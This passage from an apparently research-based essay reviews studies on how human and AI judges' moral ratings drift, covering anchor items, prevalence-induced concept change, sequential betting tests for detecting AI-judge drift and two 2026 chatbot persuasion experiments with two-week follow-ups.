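The most relevant evidence on moral anchors comes from medical ethics. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of invented patients and asked which patient should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life they would gain and time on the waiting list. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared repeatedly, with the patients and their features in a different order.

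In the larger of the two experiments, with 82 people, three of the repeated pairs were easy, and almost everyone chose the same patient. Individuals stuck to their own usual choice in these pairs about 99% of the time. The other three pairs divided opinion, and individuals departed from their usual choice 12 to 14% of the time. Misclicks explain little of this, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8 to 20% of people switched sides when asked again about dilemmas that involved sacrificing some people to save others.

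Instability looks worse in a study with only two waves. Someone who chooses patient A 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give different answers in the two waves with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%. A team that saw a quarter of such judges switch answers might infer a lot of drift even though nobody's values had changed.

One way to distinguish noise from change is to check whether disagreement grows with time. If it were only noise, answers a day apart should differ as often as answers two weeks apart. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) tested this with 404 people who completed three to five sessions of decisions about who should get a kidney. They fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 answers in a session to estimate how that person weighed the patients' features. The further apart a person's two sessions were, the less the two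 models agreed about new pairs of patients. This suggests some people did begin to decide differently.

Their values had not necessarily changed. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants used fewer features in later sessions. These participants might have concluded that only a few features matter, or grown tired of reading all eight. A debate judge who has answered similar questions for months could also start taking shortcuts, so it would help to record how long each answer takes and occasionally ask for reasons.

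Modelling the weights also helps researchers distinguish a general shift in ratings from a change in values. The first version of the scientists' study found higher overall scores but no significant change in the weight that people gave to originality, clarity and the other qualities, although with 57 people this was weak evidence that the weights were stable. A debate judge may likewise become more lenient towards every restriction on speech while still giving harm and liberty the same relative weight, and researchers can't see this from the overall ratings alone.

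### Judges with no settled view

Some people answer inconsistently because they had no opinion in the first place. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political question more than once, their answers often correlated only weakly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the same thing happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train chatbots on people's ratings of the chatbots' replies. In one public dataset, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

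Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real preference, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. In one of these 14, a chatbot gave a neutral reply when asked whether Kanye West is a good role model. One person gave the reply 87 points and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The classification depends heavily on the content of the exchange. A large gap on a greeting, for example, counts as a non-attitude because there is so little to have an attitude about. Which explanation was right couldn't be determined from the ratings alone.

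A study of drift can mistake a newly formed opinion for a changed one. Suppose a judge answers an anchor three times before starting work and gives it 3, 8 and 5. After six months of debates, she gives it 7, 7 and 8. Her average has risen by two points, but she had no clear position to drift from, so she has probably formed a view for the first time. The developers should still want to know, because her verdicts will be different from now on, but it would be wrong to report that debate had overturned her values. A single answer before the programme began would have hidden how inconsistent her early answers were, which is a good reason to ask several times at the start and to offer "I have no view" as an answer.

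Dropping the unstable judges could bias the results. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, the more inconsistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's classification of 18.6% of the requests. A drift study should keep such judges and report the results with and without them, as Zhang and colleagues eventually did with their outliers.

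### Choosing the anchors

Contested cases make better anchors than easy ones, even though judges' answers to them are less stable. Suppose each judge has a 50% chance of siding with a town that refuses a permit for an offensive march, and drift adds 0.2 to the logit of that chance. Support rises to 55%. If the chance had started at 99%, the same drift would raise it only to 99.2%. The noise in the answers would be five times smaller, but the shift would be more than 25 times smaller, so the drift would be harder to detect. A few easy cases are still worth including, because a judge who starts getting them "wrong" has probably stopped paying attention.

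Good anchor items divide people and also show some movement within individuals, though not so much that the answers look random. Disagreement between people isn't enough, because half the judges might be firmly for abortion rights and the other half firmly against, and hardly anyone would change their answer. Asking a pilot group twice shows how much individuals' answers move.

The anchor's subject should be unlikely to appear in the news. Kidney allocation is a good choice because it raises hard questions about need, fairness and responsibility but seldom gets news coverage. Answers to a question about asylum might shift every time a migrant boat sinks, and even with control judges, differences in how people react to the news would make a small effect of judging harder to see. It also helps if the anchor states all the relevant facts, so that judges have less reason to bring in something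 they learned from a debate. No debate in the programme should be about the anchor.

Researchers can then hide the anchors among similar cases that appear only once. In the kidney experiment with 404 people, the repeated pairs each appeared twice and took up 12 of the 60 places in each session, and the order of the patients and features changed every time. A judge who recognises an anchor may repeat her old answer to look consistent. Longer gaps between waves should make recognition less likely, although no interval guarantees forgetting. Judges will probably remember a vivid story about a named family longer than a list of two patients' features.

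Alternate forms offer more protection. The town that refuses a permit for a march could become a university that refuses a hall to a speaker, with the same kind of insult and the same risk of disorder. But people can react very differently to cases that look equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who scored a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm, and a reworded version of the same request at 0.

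To remove the difference between the forms, researchers can randomly give half the judges the town first and the university second, and reverse the order for the rest. If the university case attracts *d* more points of support, then:

**town first: change = drift + *d***

**university first: change = drift − *d***

The drift is the average of the two changes. If the first group's support rises by 0.9 points and the second group's by 0.1, drift accounts for 0.5 and the difference between the forms for 0.4. This works for groups but not individuals, because each judge sees the forms in only one order.

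### Continuous monitoring of an AI judge

Anchors are much easier to use when the judge is an AI model, because it can score the same item hundreds of times without remembering it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) considers a company that uses an AI judge to score its chatbot's replies. If the scores fall, the chatbot may have become worse, or the judge's supplier may have updated it without telling anyone.

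Li solves this by setting aside 200 replies that people have already rated and inserting one after every few new replies for the current judge to score. These replies and their human ratings never change, so if the judge begins to score them lower than before, the judge has changed, whether or not the chatbot has too.

A single test for such a change at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm, but repeating the test after every new score makes a false alarm much more likely. Li simulated one such routine, which applied a standard test to a rolling window of recent scores, and got a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

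Li replaces the repeated test with a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets before each anchor that the judge has become harsher. Let *g* be the gap between the judge's score and the human rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let *q* be the average gap at the start. After each anchor:

**new wealth = old wealth × (1 + *λ*(*q* − *g*))**

The stake, *λ*, depends only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, *g* equals *q* on average and the bet is fair. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, someone who starts a fair game with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, however long they play and however often anyone checks their winnings. Li runs ten such gamblers, one for harsher and one for more lenient scoring on each of five qualities, and raises the alarm when any of them reaches £100, so the total chance of a false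 alarm is at most 10%.

If the judge has become harsher, the gambler's money grows quickly. With *q* = 0.5, *λ* = 1 and a new gap of 0.4 every time, each bet multiplies it by 1.1, and it passes £100 at the 49th anchor. In Li's simulations, the method gave false alarms in 2 of 60 runs in which the judge didn't change. When Li switched the judge from one Gemini model to another, which raised the average scores by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs. With only 50 anchors, scored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs.

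A second set of bets tracks the scores of the new replies. A harsher judge also makes the chatbot look worse, so the chatbot's alarm may go off before the anchors' alarm. Li's rule therefore attributes the change to the judge if the anchors' alarm goes off first or within a set window of replies after the chatbot's. With a window of 300 replies, the rule gave the right explanation in 110 of 120 runs where Li told the judge to score more strictly. It did badly with too few anchors, wrongly attributing an artificial shift in the scores to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs of one test.

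### Why human anchors can move for other reasons

Li proves that a judge's answers to anchor items can shift only if the judge changes. This result is useful for AI judges, where such a change means a new model or new instructions. But a person can change for many reasons that may have nothing to do with the debates. She may answer an anchor item differently because she remembers it, because she saw a documentary about it last week, or because her father has just joined the waiting list for a kidney.

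Li's proof also relies on the assumption that the chatbot's replies don't affect the AI judge, so a change in the chatbot can't change the judge's answers to the anchors. This assumption fails in debate training, where a human judge's answers to the anchors can shift because the debaters have become more persuasive. A shift in those answers therefore can't establish that only the judge has changed.

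Li can also measure how far an AI judge has moved from human ratings, but on a moral question the only available reference is usually the judge's own earlier answer, which was noisy too. Even for AI judges, Li warns that the ratings can go out of date if people's idea of a good reply changes, and recommends collecting new ones from time to time. But replacing a moral anchor's reference answer with a newer one would erase part of the drift the anchor was meant to measure.

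The betting method can still work for people if the bets compare debate judges with control judges. Suppose researchers recruit people in matched pairs and toss a coin to decide which one will judge debates. After three months, both answer the anchors again. The researchers start with £1, multiply it by 1.3 whenever the debate judge has moved further than their partner towards restricting speech, and multiply it by 0.7 whenever the partner has moved further. They skip ties and use each pair once. If judging debates has no effect, the two outcomes are equally likely, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%, even if someone checks the total after every pair. If the debate judge moves further in 65% of pairs, reaching £20 will take about 66 pairs on average.

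## Moral judgments that shift when the mix of cases changes

The cases around an anchor item can change even when the item itself stays the same. A town's refusal to permit a march can look harsh to someone who has spent a month on debates about noise limits at protests, and mild to someone who has spent the month on debates about prison sentences for bloggers. Their judgments can differ this way even if neither person has changed how much they value free speech.

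### Dots, faces and research proposals

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested what people do when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. In their first experiment, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, each for half a second, and pressed a key to say whether the dot was blue. The colours ran in small steps from very purple to very blue. Half the dots shown to one group came from the blue end of the range throughout, while for the other group that share fell from 50% to 6%. The first group kept judging the same colours the same way, but the second began calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

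Six more experiments varied the task:

| What people judged | Participants | Judgements each | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 39 | 1,000 | Told people that blue dots would become rarer |
| Dots | 91 | 800 | Asked some people to stay consistent, and offered some of those a reward |
| Dots | 37 | 800 | Made blue dots rare suddenly for some people |
| Dots | 22 | 1,000 | Made blue dots more common |
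| Faces, threatening or not | 48 | 800 | Made threatening faces rarer |
| Research proposals, to approve or reject | 84 | 240 | Made unethical proposals rarer |

When blue dots became more common, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. In all the other experiments, people expanded the category as clear examples of it became rare.

Neither the warning nor the reward, $10 for each of the five most consistent participants, prevented this. But the reward may have helped. In the researchers' statistical model, the effect was about 30% smaller among people who had both the instruction and the reward than among people who had neither, and the instruction alone didn't reduce it. Levari and colleagues tried these measures only on dots, so a warning or a bonus might work better or worse on moral cases.

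The experiment with research proposals comes closest to a debate judge's work. Students played members of an ethics board and read proposals of a sentence or two, which online raters had already scored. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching, tell them it relieves itching, and record their reactions. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals stayed at a third throughout. For the rest, it fell to about 4%, or roughly three of the last 72. Only the students who saw this drop became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals.

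The proposals had no correct answers, only the raters' average opinion. The experiment therefore shows that the students became stricter during the session, but it doesn't show that they were wrong at the start or at the end.

### How well the finding has held up

Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, repeated the dots and ethics tasks with 60 younger and 60 older adults. For example, 33% of younger adults initially rejected a proposal about a third of the way up the scale from unethical to ethical, and 50% rejected it as unethical proposals became rarer. Among the older adults, whose average age was 70, the effect on ethical decisions was not significant (p = 0.13).

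*‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 138 students in Germany decided whether 240 short descriptions of behaviour were signs of mental illness. When clear cases became rare, the students applied the label more readily (p = 0.02), but the effect was small. The researchers estimated that their study had only a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

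Devine and colleagues reported that young women became more likely to call other women's bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common. Clearer Thinking (2024), an organisation that replicates published psychology experiments, repeated the task with 201 women and found no significant effect (p = 0.26). It blamed the design, because the bodies people disagreed about were in the group that became rare. Each woman in the changing condition saw only about 12 images from that whole group in her last 200. Shifts show up in judgments of ambiguous cases, so a drift study has to keep presenting these cases even if they disappear from the debates.

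### Why the line moves

Medical Xpress (2018) quoted Gilbert as saying that nobody yet knew what could prevent the effect. Researchers have since found two ways to prevent it, and each suggests a different explanation for why it happens.

Feedback can reverse the way judgments shift when the mix of cases changes. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) told people after each dot whether their answer was right, using an arbitrary dividing line between blue and purple. As blue dots became rarer, these people called fewer ambiguous dots blue. Without feedback, the same people called more of them blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "no" unusually often, suspect they have become too strict about what counts as blue, and compensate. People with feedback see that most of their mistakes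 are now false alarms and become more cautious.

A judge of moral debates gets no such feedback. If the developers told judges how often they agreed with the majority, that might shift their judgments in the other direction.

The second is the range of cases. According to range-frequency theory, people judge a case partly by where it falls between the mildest and most extreme cases they have met, and partly by how many of those cases are milder. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a later experiment in which Levari made the rare category more extreme as it became rarer. This reduced or eliminated the effect. Range-frequency theory predicts this result, which is hard to explain if people are only balancing their "yes" and "no" answers.

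Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the effect is universal, since researchers have found it in judgements of women's bodies but not men's. They also trained a small neural network on a changing mix of cases, and the network favoured the category that had become common. An AI judge might therefore react to a changing mix differently from a person.

### How milder debates can imitate drift

Debate training routinely changes the mix of cases that judges see. If judges keep voting against debaters who defend harsh restrictions on speech, the debaters learn to defend milder ones when they have a choice. The developers may also change the questions.

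Suppose a judge rates how excessive various restrictions on speech are, from 0 to 10. To follow what happens, give each restriction a fixed severity, from 0 for asking a heckler to be quiet to 100 for imprisoning someone who criticised the government. The anchor item, the town that refuses a permit for an offensive march, has a severity of 50. If the judge gives equal weight to the two parts of range-frequency theory, then:

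**rating = 10 × (½ × position in the range + ½ × share of recent cases that are milder)**

| Month | Severity of ten recent cases | Position in the range | Share milder | Rating of the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| June, few harsh cases | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 70, 100 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6.5 |
| June, harshest cases gone | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 60, 70 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 7.6 |

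The anchor's rating rises by 1.5 points when harsh cases become rarer and by 2.6 when the harshest disappear, even though the judge's view of how severe each restriction is hasn't changed since January. The weights are invented, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on them.

This rise would pass most of the checks for drift. If researchers repeated the anchor two days later, she would give it 6.5 again, so noise can't explain the change. Control judges would stay at 5.0, so the researchers would correctly attribute the rise to judging, but they might also conclude that the debates had persuaded her to value free speech more. A transfer question wouldn't necessarily correct them. If they asked about a university that refuses a hall to an offensive speaker, she would compare that with the same mild cases and rate it higher too.

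Her verdicts could change too. If she votes against any restriction she rates above 6, she would have accepted the town's refusal in January but would reject it in June. This change matters most when the debate is about whether to allow something, which is also what the students on the ethics board had to decide. When two debaters defend rival restrictions, she compares them with each other, so a general increase in her strictness should matter less.

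### Keeping the surrounding cases constant

Researchers can present the anchors in a session separate from the debates, with the same other cases each time. In the example, they could present the town's refusal with the ten January cases in both months. If the judge compared it only with those cases, her rating would be 5.0 both times.

But she may still remember the debates. If she gave the ten June cases with few harsh ones as much weight as the ten in the session, 13 of the 20 would be milder than the anchor and her rating would be 5.75, so half of the false shift would remain.

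The experiments give mixed evidence on how long such a shift lasts. In Lyu and colleagues' study, people who had become more cautious while receiving feedback stayed cautious in the next block of dots, when the feedback had stopped and blue dots were common again. People who had expanded their idea of blue without feedback seemed to return to their original standard in the next block, but they received feedback in that block, which may have corrected them. Both blocks were short and unlike months of debates.

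Researchers could randomly assign half the judges to take the anchor session the day after their last debate and the other half to take it after two weeks off. A smaller shift after the break would suggest that the recent mix of cases was responsible. However, a real change of mind can also fade in two weeks, so the comparison wouldn't be conclusive.

Placing some anchors among the ordinary debates is also useful, because the AI systems learn from the verdicts judges give there. If the anchors' ratings rise among the debates but not in the separate session, the most likely cause is the changing mix of cases. The training signal has then changed, even though the judge's values probably haven't.

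### Asking which case is worse

A choice between two cases avoids the question of where to draw the line. Let *s* be how bad a case seems to the judge and *c* the point at which she calls something unacceptable. Leaving out random error:

**calls case A unacceptable if *s*(A) > *c***

**chooses A as worse than B if *s*(A) > *s*(B)**

A stricter judge has a lower *c*, which affects the first answer but not the second. To avoid the effect of *c*, the judge has to compare two cases, because choosing between "approve" and "reject" for a single case still depends on *c*.

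Lyu and colleagues' results give this some support. When blue dots became rare, people moved the line between blue and not blue, but their ability to tell the two apart stayed about the same. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, that ability fell by about a tenth in some conditions, so a changing mix might make choices slightly noisier. None of these studies had people choose between two moral cases while the mix changed.

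Choosing which cases to pair is harder. To find out whether a judge has come to value free speech more, researchers have to set it against another value. They might ask which town acted worse: the one that refused the march, or one that let the march pass a minority's place of worship during a service. Suppose that in January the refusal seems to her a 5.0 in badness and the permission a 5.5, so she picks the permission as worse. If only the free-speech cases she sees become milder, the refusal may seem a 6.5 by June while the permission stays at 5.5. She will then pick the refusal, just as she would if she had come to value free speech more.

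This happens if she judges each case against others of its kind and the mix changes how bad the case seems, not only where she draws the line. The mix may well be able to do this. The conference abstract *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports that when 90% of the colours people saw came from one category, their sense of how similar the colours were also changed, even though nobody had asked them to name a category.

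Pairing two restrictions on speech would largely avoid this contrast effect, because the milder debates should make both look worse. But a judge who had really come to care more about free speech might also keep ranking them in the same order, so the pairs least affected by contrast are also the least able to reveal drift. A reasonable compromise is to use pairs that set different values against each other, but rely mainly on subjects where the mix of both kinds of case has stayed roughly the same.

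### Control judges who see the same cases

Ordinary control judges can't reveal the effect of a changing mix of cases because they never see that mix. Researchers could add control judges who rate a short summary of each case without reading the debate. Each would receive the same cases in the same order as one debate judge, so the mix would change for both at the same time.

If the debate judges' rating of the anchor rose by 1.9 points and these control judges' rating rose by 1.5, the arguments would account for the remaining 0.4. Subtracting the control judges' change also removes the effects of current events and repeated surveys, as it does with ordinary control judges.

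The subtraction works only if the changing mix affects both groups equally, and timing could prevent that. Devine and colleagues note that the effect in the original experiments was smallest for research proposals, which were about five seconds apart, while dots were less than a second apart. Debates are several minutes apart. Suppose the mix raised the debate judges' ratings by only 0.5 because they saw the cases so far apart. The arguments would then have added 1.4 points, but the subtraction would still give 0.4. Control judges could spend the length of a debate reading something unrelated between cases, but they would then cost nearly as much as the debate judges.

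These control judges may also change their values. Someone who thinks about several hundred restrictions on speech might reach a new view of free speech without hearing any debater's argument. Subtracting their shift would then remove real drift along with the effect of contrast.

Bringing back the January mix for a few weeks would help show which had happened. If the anchor's rating returned to 5.0, the milder cases had probably only made the anchor look worse by comparison. If the rating stayed at 6.5 for months, it would be hard to argue that her values hadn't changed, even if a change in the mix had started the shift.

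## Repeated moral surveys: two chatbot experiments with two-week follow-ups

In two experiments from April 2026, people discussed moral cases with a chatbot, judged them immediately afterwards, and judged them again about two weeks later. Neither experiment involved a debate, but they come closer than any earlier study to measuring how much of a change in moral judgement lasts.

### Two chatbots with opposite principles

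Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o. (This is a different Lyu from the one who studied coloured dots.) One chatbot made deontological arguments, which apply moral rules, such as the rule against killing, whatever the consequences. The other made utilitarian arguments, which favour whatever would produce the most well-being overall.

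In their first study, 124 people completed three waves. They first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots. People discussed each dilemma with it, averaging about two and a half exchanges, and after each discussion they judged whether the act in the dilemma was appropriate. Two weeks later, they judged the same dilemmas alone again.

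### Two reasons for the same answer

Someone who approves of sacrificing one person to save two may care a lot about saving lives, or may just not mind causing harm. Counting approvals can't distinguish the two. To separate them, Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, which presents each dilemma in two versions.

Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, give the example of a driver who is about to hit a mother and her child and can avoid them only by swerving into an old lady. In this incongruent version, a rule against harming people forbids swerving, but swerving saves more lives, so the two principles conflict. In the congruent version, a group of children is standing where the old lady was, so both principles forbid swerving.

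The method assumes that a person decides by outcomes with probability *U*. If outcomes don't decide the matter, the person rejects the harmful act with probability *D*, because it is harmful, and otherwise accepts it. Therefore:

**share of congruent dilemmas in which the person rejects harm = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D***

**share of incongruent dilemmas in which the person rejects harm = (1 − *U*)*D***

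Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*. Dividing the second line by 1 − *U* then gives *D*. Here is an invented person who answers ten dilemmas of each kind:

| | Rejects harm, congruent | Rejects harm, incongruent | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Later, if she cares more about outcomes | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Later, if she minds causing harm less | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

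In the incongruent dilemmas she changes by the same amount either way. Only the congruent dilemmas show why.

*D* is undefined for someone who always chooses the better outcome, because that person's *U* is 1 and *D* becomes zero divided by zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded one such participant from the first study and four from the second. A drift study that did the same might exclude the judges whose views had moved furthest.

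### What remained after two weeks

The scores below appear to be standardised, so that 0 is roughly the average across all waves and 1 is about one standard deviation.

| Chatbot argued from | Inclination | Before | During the session | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Rules (*D*) | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rules | Outcomes (*U*) | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcomes | Rules (*D*) | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
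| Outcomes | Outcomes (*U*) | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the inclination it argued for. Lyu and colleagues measured the difference between the two groups with Cohen's *d*, the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation. During the session, *d* was 0.90 for rules and 0.98 for outcomes. Two weeks later, it was 0.53 and 0.73. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.90 means that a random member of the rules group would score higher on *D* than a random member of the outcomes group about 74% of the time. At 0.53, the figure is 65%.

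These are large effects for one session, and all four differences are statistically significant. But with 124 people, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 0.53 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

Lyu and colleagues also conclude that the shift towards rules faded while the shift towards outcomes remained stable, but the experiment gives little reason to think that one kind of change lasts longer. The shift towards rules fell by 0.23 (p = 0.017) and the shift towards outcomes fell by 0.16 (p = 0.116). Only the first fall was significant, but the difference between them is 0.07, with a standard error of about 0.14.

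The follow-up also gives a rough estimate of how much of a shift survives. The gap between the groups' average scores shrank from 0.90 to 0.52 for rules and from 0.94 to 0.77 for outcomes, so about 58% and 82% of it remained. If a shift fades at a constant rate, the daily survival rate (*r*) is about 96.2% for rules and 98.6% for outcomes. For a judge who reads one debate a day, each pushing her rating by 0.1 points (*e*) in the same direction, the formula *e*/(1 − *r*) gives a total shift of 2.6 points at the first rate and 7.1 at the second. The assumption of constant fading is untested because only one survey wave followed the session.

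The survival figures may be too high as well. People judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers and repeated them. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this, but some of the dilemmas are hard to forget, such as the one with a mother, a child and an old lady in the road.

### What two opposed groups can show

Randomly assigning people to opposite chatbots is a good way to show that the content of the arguments mattered. Both groups took the same surveys, lived through the same weeks and spent an evening's worth of effort on the same dilemmas. Write *c* for everything that affected both groups equally. Then:

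**change in the rules group = *c* + effect of arguing from rules**

**change in the outcomes group = *c* + effect of arguing from outcomes**

Subtracting one from the other removes *c* and leaves the difference between the two effects. It doesn't reveal the size of either.

For example, *D* rose by 0.83 in the rules group during the session and fell by 0.05 in the outcomes group. If *c* was zero, the rules chatbot caused nearly all the change, as Lyu and colleagues conclude. But if discussing dilemmas with anyone raises *D* by 0.4, the rules chatbot added 0.43 and the outcomes chatbot subtracted 0.45. Both accounts fit the data exactly. A shared effect is plausible, because both chatbots got people thinking about reasons, and *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports such an effect in its title.

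The second study, of 274 Americans, had a control group that the first lacked: some participants judged the dilemmas without talking to a chatbot. Their average *D* was −0.18, close to the −0.28 of those who talked to the outcomes chatbot, so there is little sign of a large shared effect on *D*. However, the rules chatbot also lowered *U* in this study, to −0.59 compared with 0.01 in the control group, whereas the corresponding fall in the first study was small and not significant. The chatbots' effects were therefore less selective than the first study suggested.

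The second study had no follow-up, so nobody knows what an untreated group would have done over the two weeks. This matters more for a study of debate judges than it did for Lyu and colleagues. Suppose half the judges read debates in which the stronger debater argues from rules, and the other half read debates in which the stronger debater argues from outcomes. If a year of this makes both halves equally reluctant to restrict speech, comparing them will show no drift, and developers would need control judges to detect it.

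### From dilemmas to policies

After the dilemmas, participants in the second study rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with 11 policies and how willing they were to vote for them. The policies included abortion rights, compulsory organ donation, a gun ban and the torture of terrorists. Nobody had discussed these policies with the chatbots, so the ratings work somewhat like answers to transfer questions.

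Lyu and colleagues report that the rules chatbot, by raising *D*, reduced agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest reduction in agreement was 0.52 points, for abortion rights. The outcomes chatbot had no significant effect through *D* for any policy.

These figures are indirect effects, which researchers calculate by multiplying two numbers. The rules chatbot raised *D* by about 0.63 compared with the untreated group. To get −0.52, each extra unit of *D* must have gone with about 0.83 points less support for abortion rights among people in the same group (0.63 × −0.83 = −0.52). Because participants were randomly assigned, the 0.63 can be attributed to the chatbot, but the −0.83 is only a correlation. A religious participant might refuse to hit the old lady and also oppose abortion, and would have done both without any chatbot. If so, the calculation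 could produce −0.52 even if the chatbot had changed nobody's view of abortion. The difference in average support between the two groups would be better evidence of transfer. The main text concentrates on the indirect effects and leaves the full analysis to a supplement.

It's also odd that greater respect for moral rules should reduce support for gun control, torture and abortion rights all at once. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who are anxious to avoid doing wrong prefer to leave existing policies alone. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) explain why standard dilemmas can't distinguish this reluctance to act from respect for rules. In the usual dilemma, the rule forbids an act, so people who follow the rule and people who dislike getting involved both do nothing. They propose adding dilemmas in which the rule requires action. For instance, a man is about to fall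 from a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley, and his body would stop it before it hit five people. Someone who follows the rule about helping others will grab his arm, while someone who prefers inaction will let him fall.

A judge panel could apply the same idea to policy questions by presenting some policies as new proposals and others as existing laws that the government might repeal. A judge who has become more cautious will resist change in both cases.

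### Five-minute conversations about misconduct

The other experiment used milder cases. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who is bad at her job and a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. After rating an act, each person talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the person's rating. For the other four, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Forty-seven of them rated all eight acts again 14 to 16 days later.

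If a person's first rating was above 5, the persuasive chatbot had instructions to lower it, for example by asking about the pressure the manager was under. If the rating was below 5, the instructions were to raise it. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random.

| Acts | People | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed, pushed up | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
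| Discussed, pushed down | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Not discussed | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Only 26 people at follow-up had rated any of the discussed acts low enough for the chatbot to push the rating up.

Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed people's moral values and that the changes lasted and grew stronger over the two weeks. They base the claim of growth on larger effect sizes at follow-up, but their own tests found no significant difference, in either direction, between the ratings after the conversation and those at follow-up. The ratings that the chatbot had pushed down fell by a further 0.17 points, the same amount as the ratings of acts that nobody had discussed.

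### Extreme ratings move without any help

The claim that the changes lasted has a more serious problem, which is regression to the mean. A rating of 8 is partly chance, because the person may have been in a severe mood or pressed a higher key than usual. That is unlikely to happen again when the same person rates the act a second time, so the second rating is lower on average. Ratings of 2 tend to rise for the same reason. The chatbot was instructed to push high ratings down and low ratings up, so regression would have made it look persuasive even if it had said nothing.

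Teng and colleagues mainly compare the discussed acts with those nobody discussed, whose average rating hardly moved. But that average combines high ratings with low ones. Suppose someone first rates two undiscussed acts 8 and 3, and later rates them 7 and 4. The average is 5.5 both times, yet each rating has moved one point in the direction the chatbot would have pushed it. If these acts had been discussed, both changes would have counted as persuasion.

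To estimate how large this effect could be, let *r* be the correlation between first and second ratings. Then, with no persuasion at all:

**expected second rating = average + *r* × (first rating − average)**

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, provide a plausible value for *r*. They asked 288 people to judge six life-and-death dilemmas twice, about a week apart, with no attempt to persuade them. The average correlation was 0.66. With this value, and the undiscussed acts' average of 5.6:

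| Acts | First rating | Expected later from regression alone | Observed two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed up | 3.19 | 4.01 | 4.67 |
| Pushed down | 7.48 | 6.84 | 6.81 |

Regression to the mean alone could account for almost the whole fall and a little over half of the rise. These shares depend on borrowed numbers. If the average is 6.1, which was the returning participants' average first rating, regression explains about 70% of the fall and two-thirds of the rise. If people are more consistent about nepotism than about killing, it explains less. But it is quite possible that the chatbot had no persuasive effect at two weeks on the ratings it had pushed down.

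Teng and colleagues checked for regression in a supplementary analysis. They divided the undiscussed acts into those with high and low first ratings and compared each set with the discussed acts that had started on the same side of 5. Only the ratings of discussed acts moved over the five-minute conversation (p = 0.045 for high first ratings and p = 0.008 for low ones). This is decent evidence that the chatbot changed people's answers immediately. Regression would plausibly be weak at first, since people can easily remember a number they chose five minutes ago.

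Over the next two weeks, the high ratings of undiscussed acts fell significantly (p = 0.005), as regression predicts, while those of discussed acts did not. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. I think it points the other way, an invented example will make clear:

| | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed, pushed down | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
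| Not discussed, equally high | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
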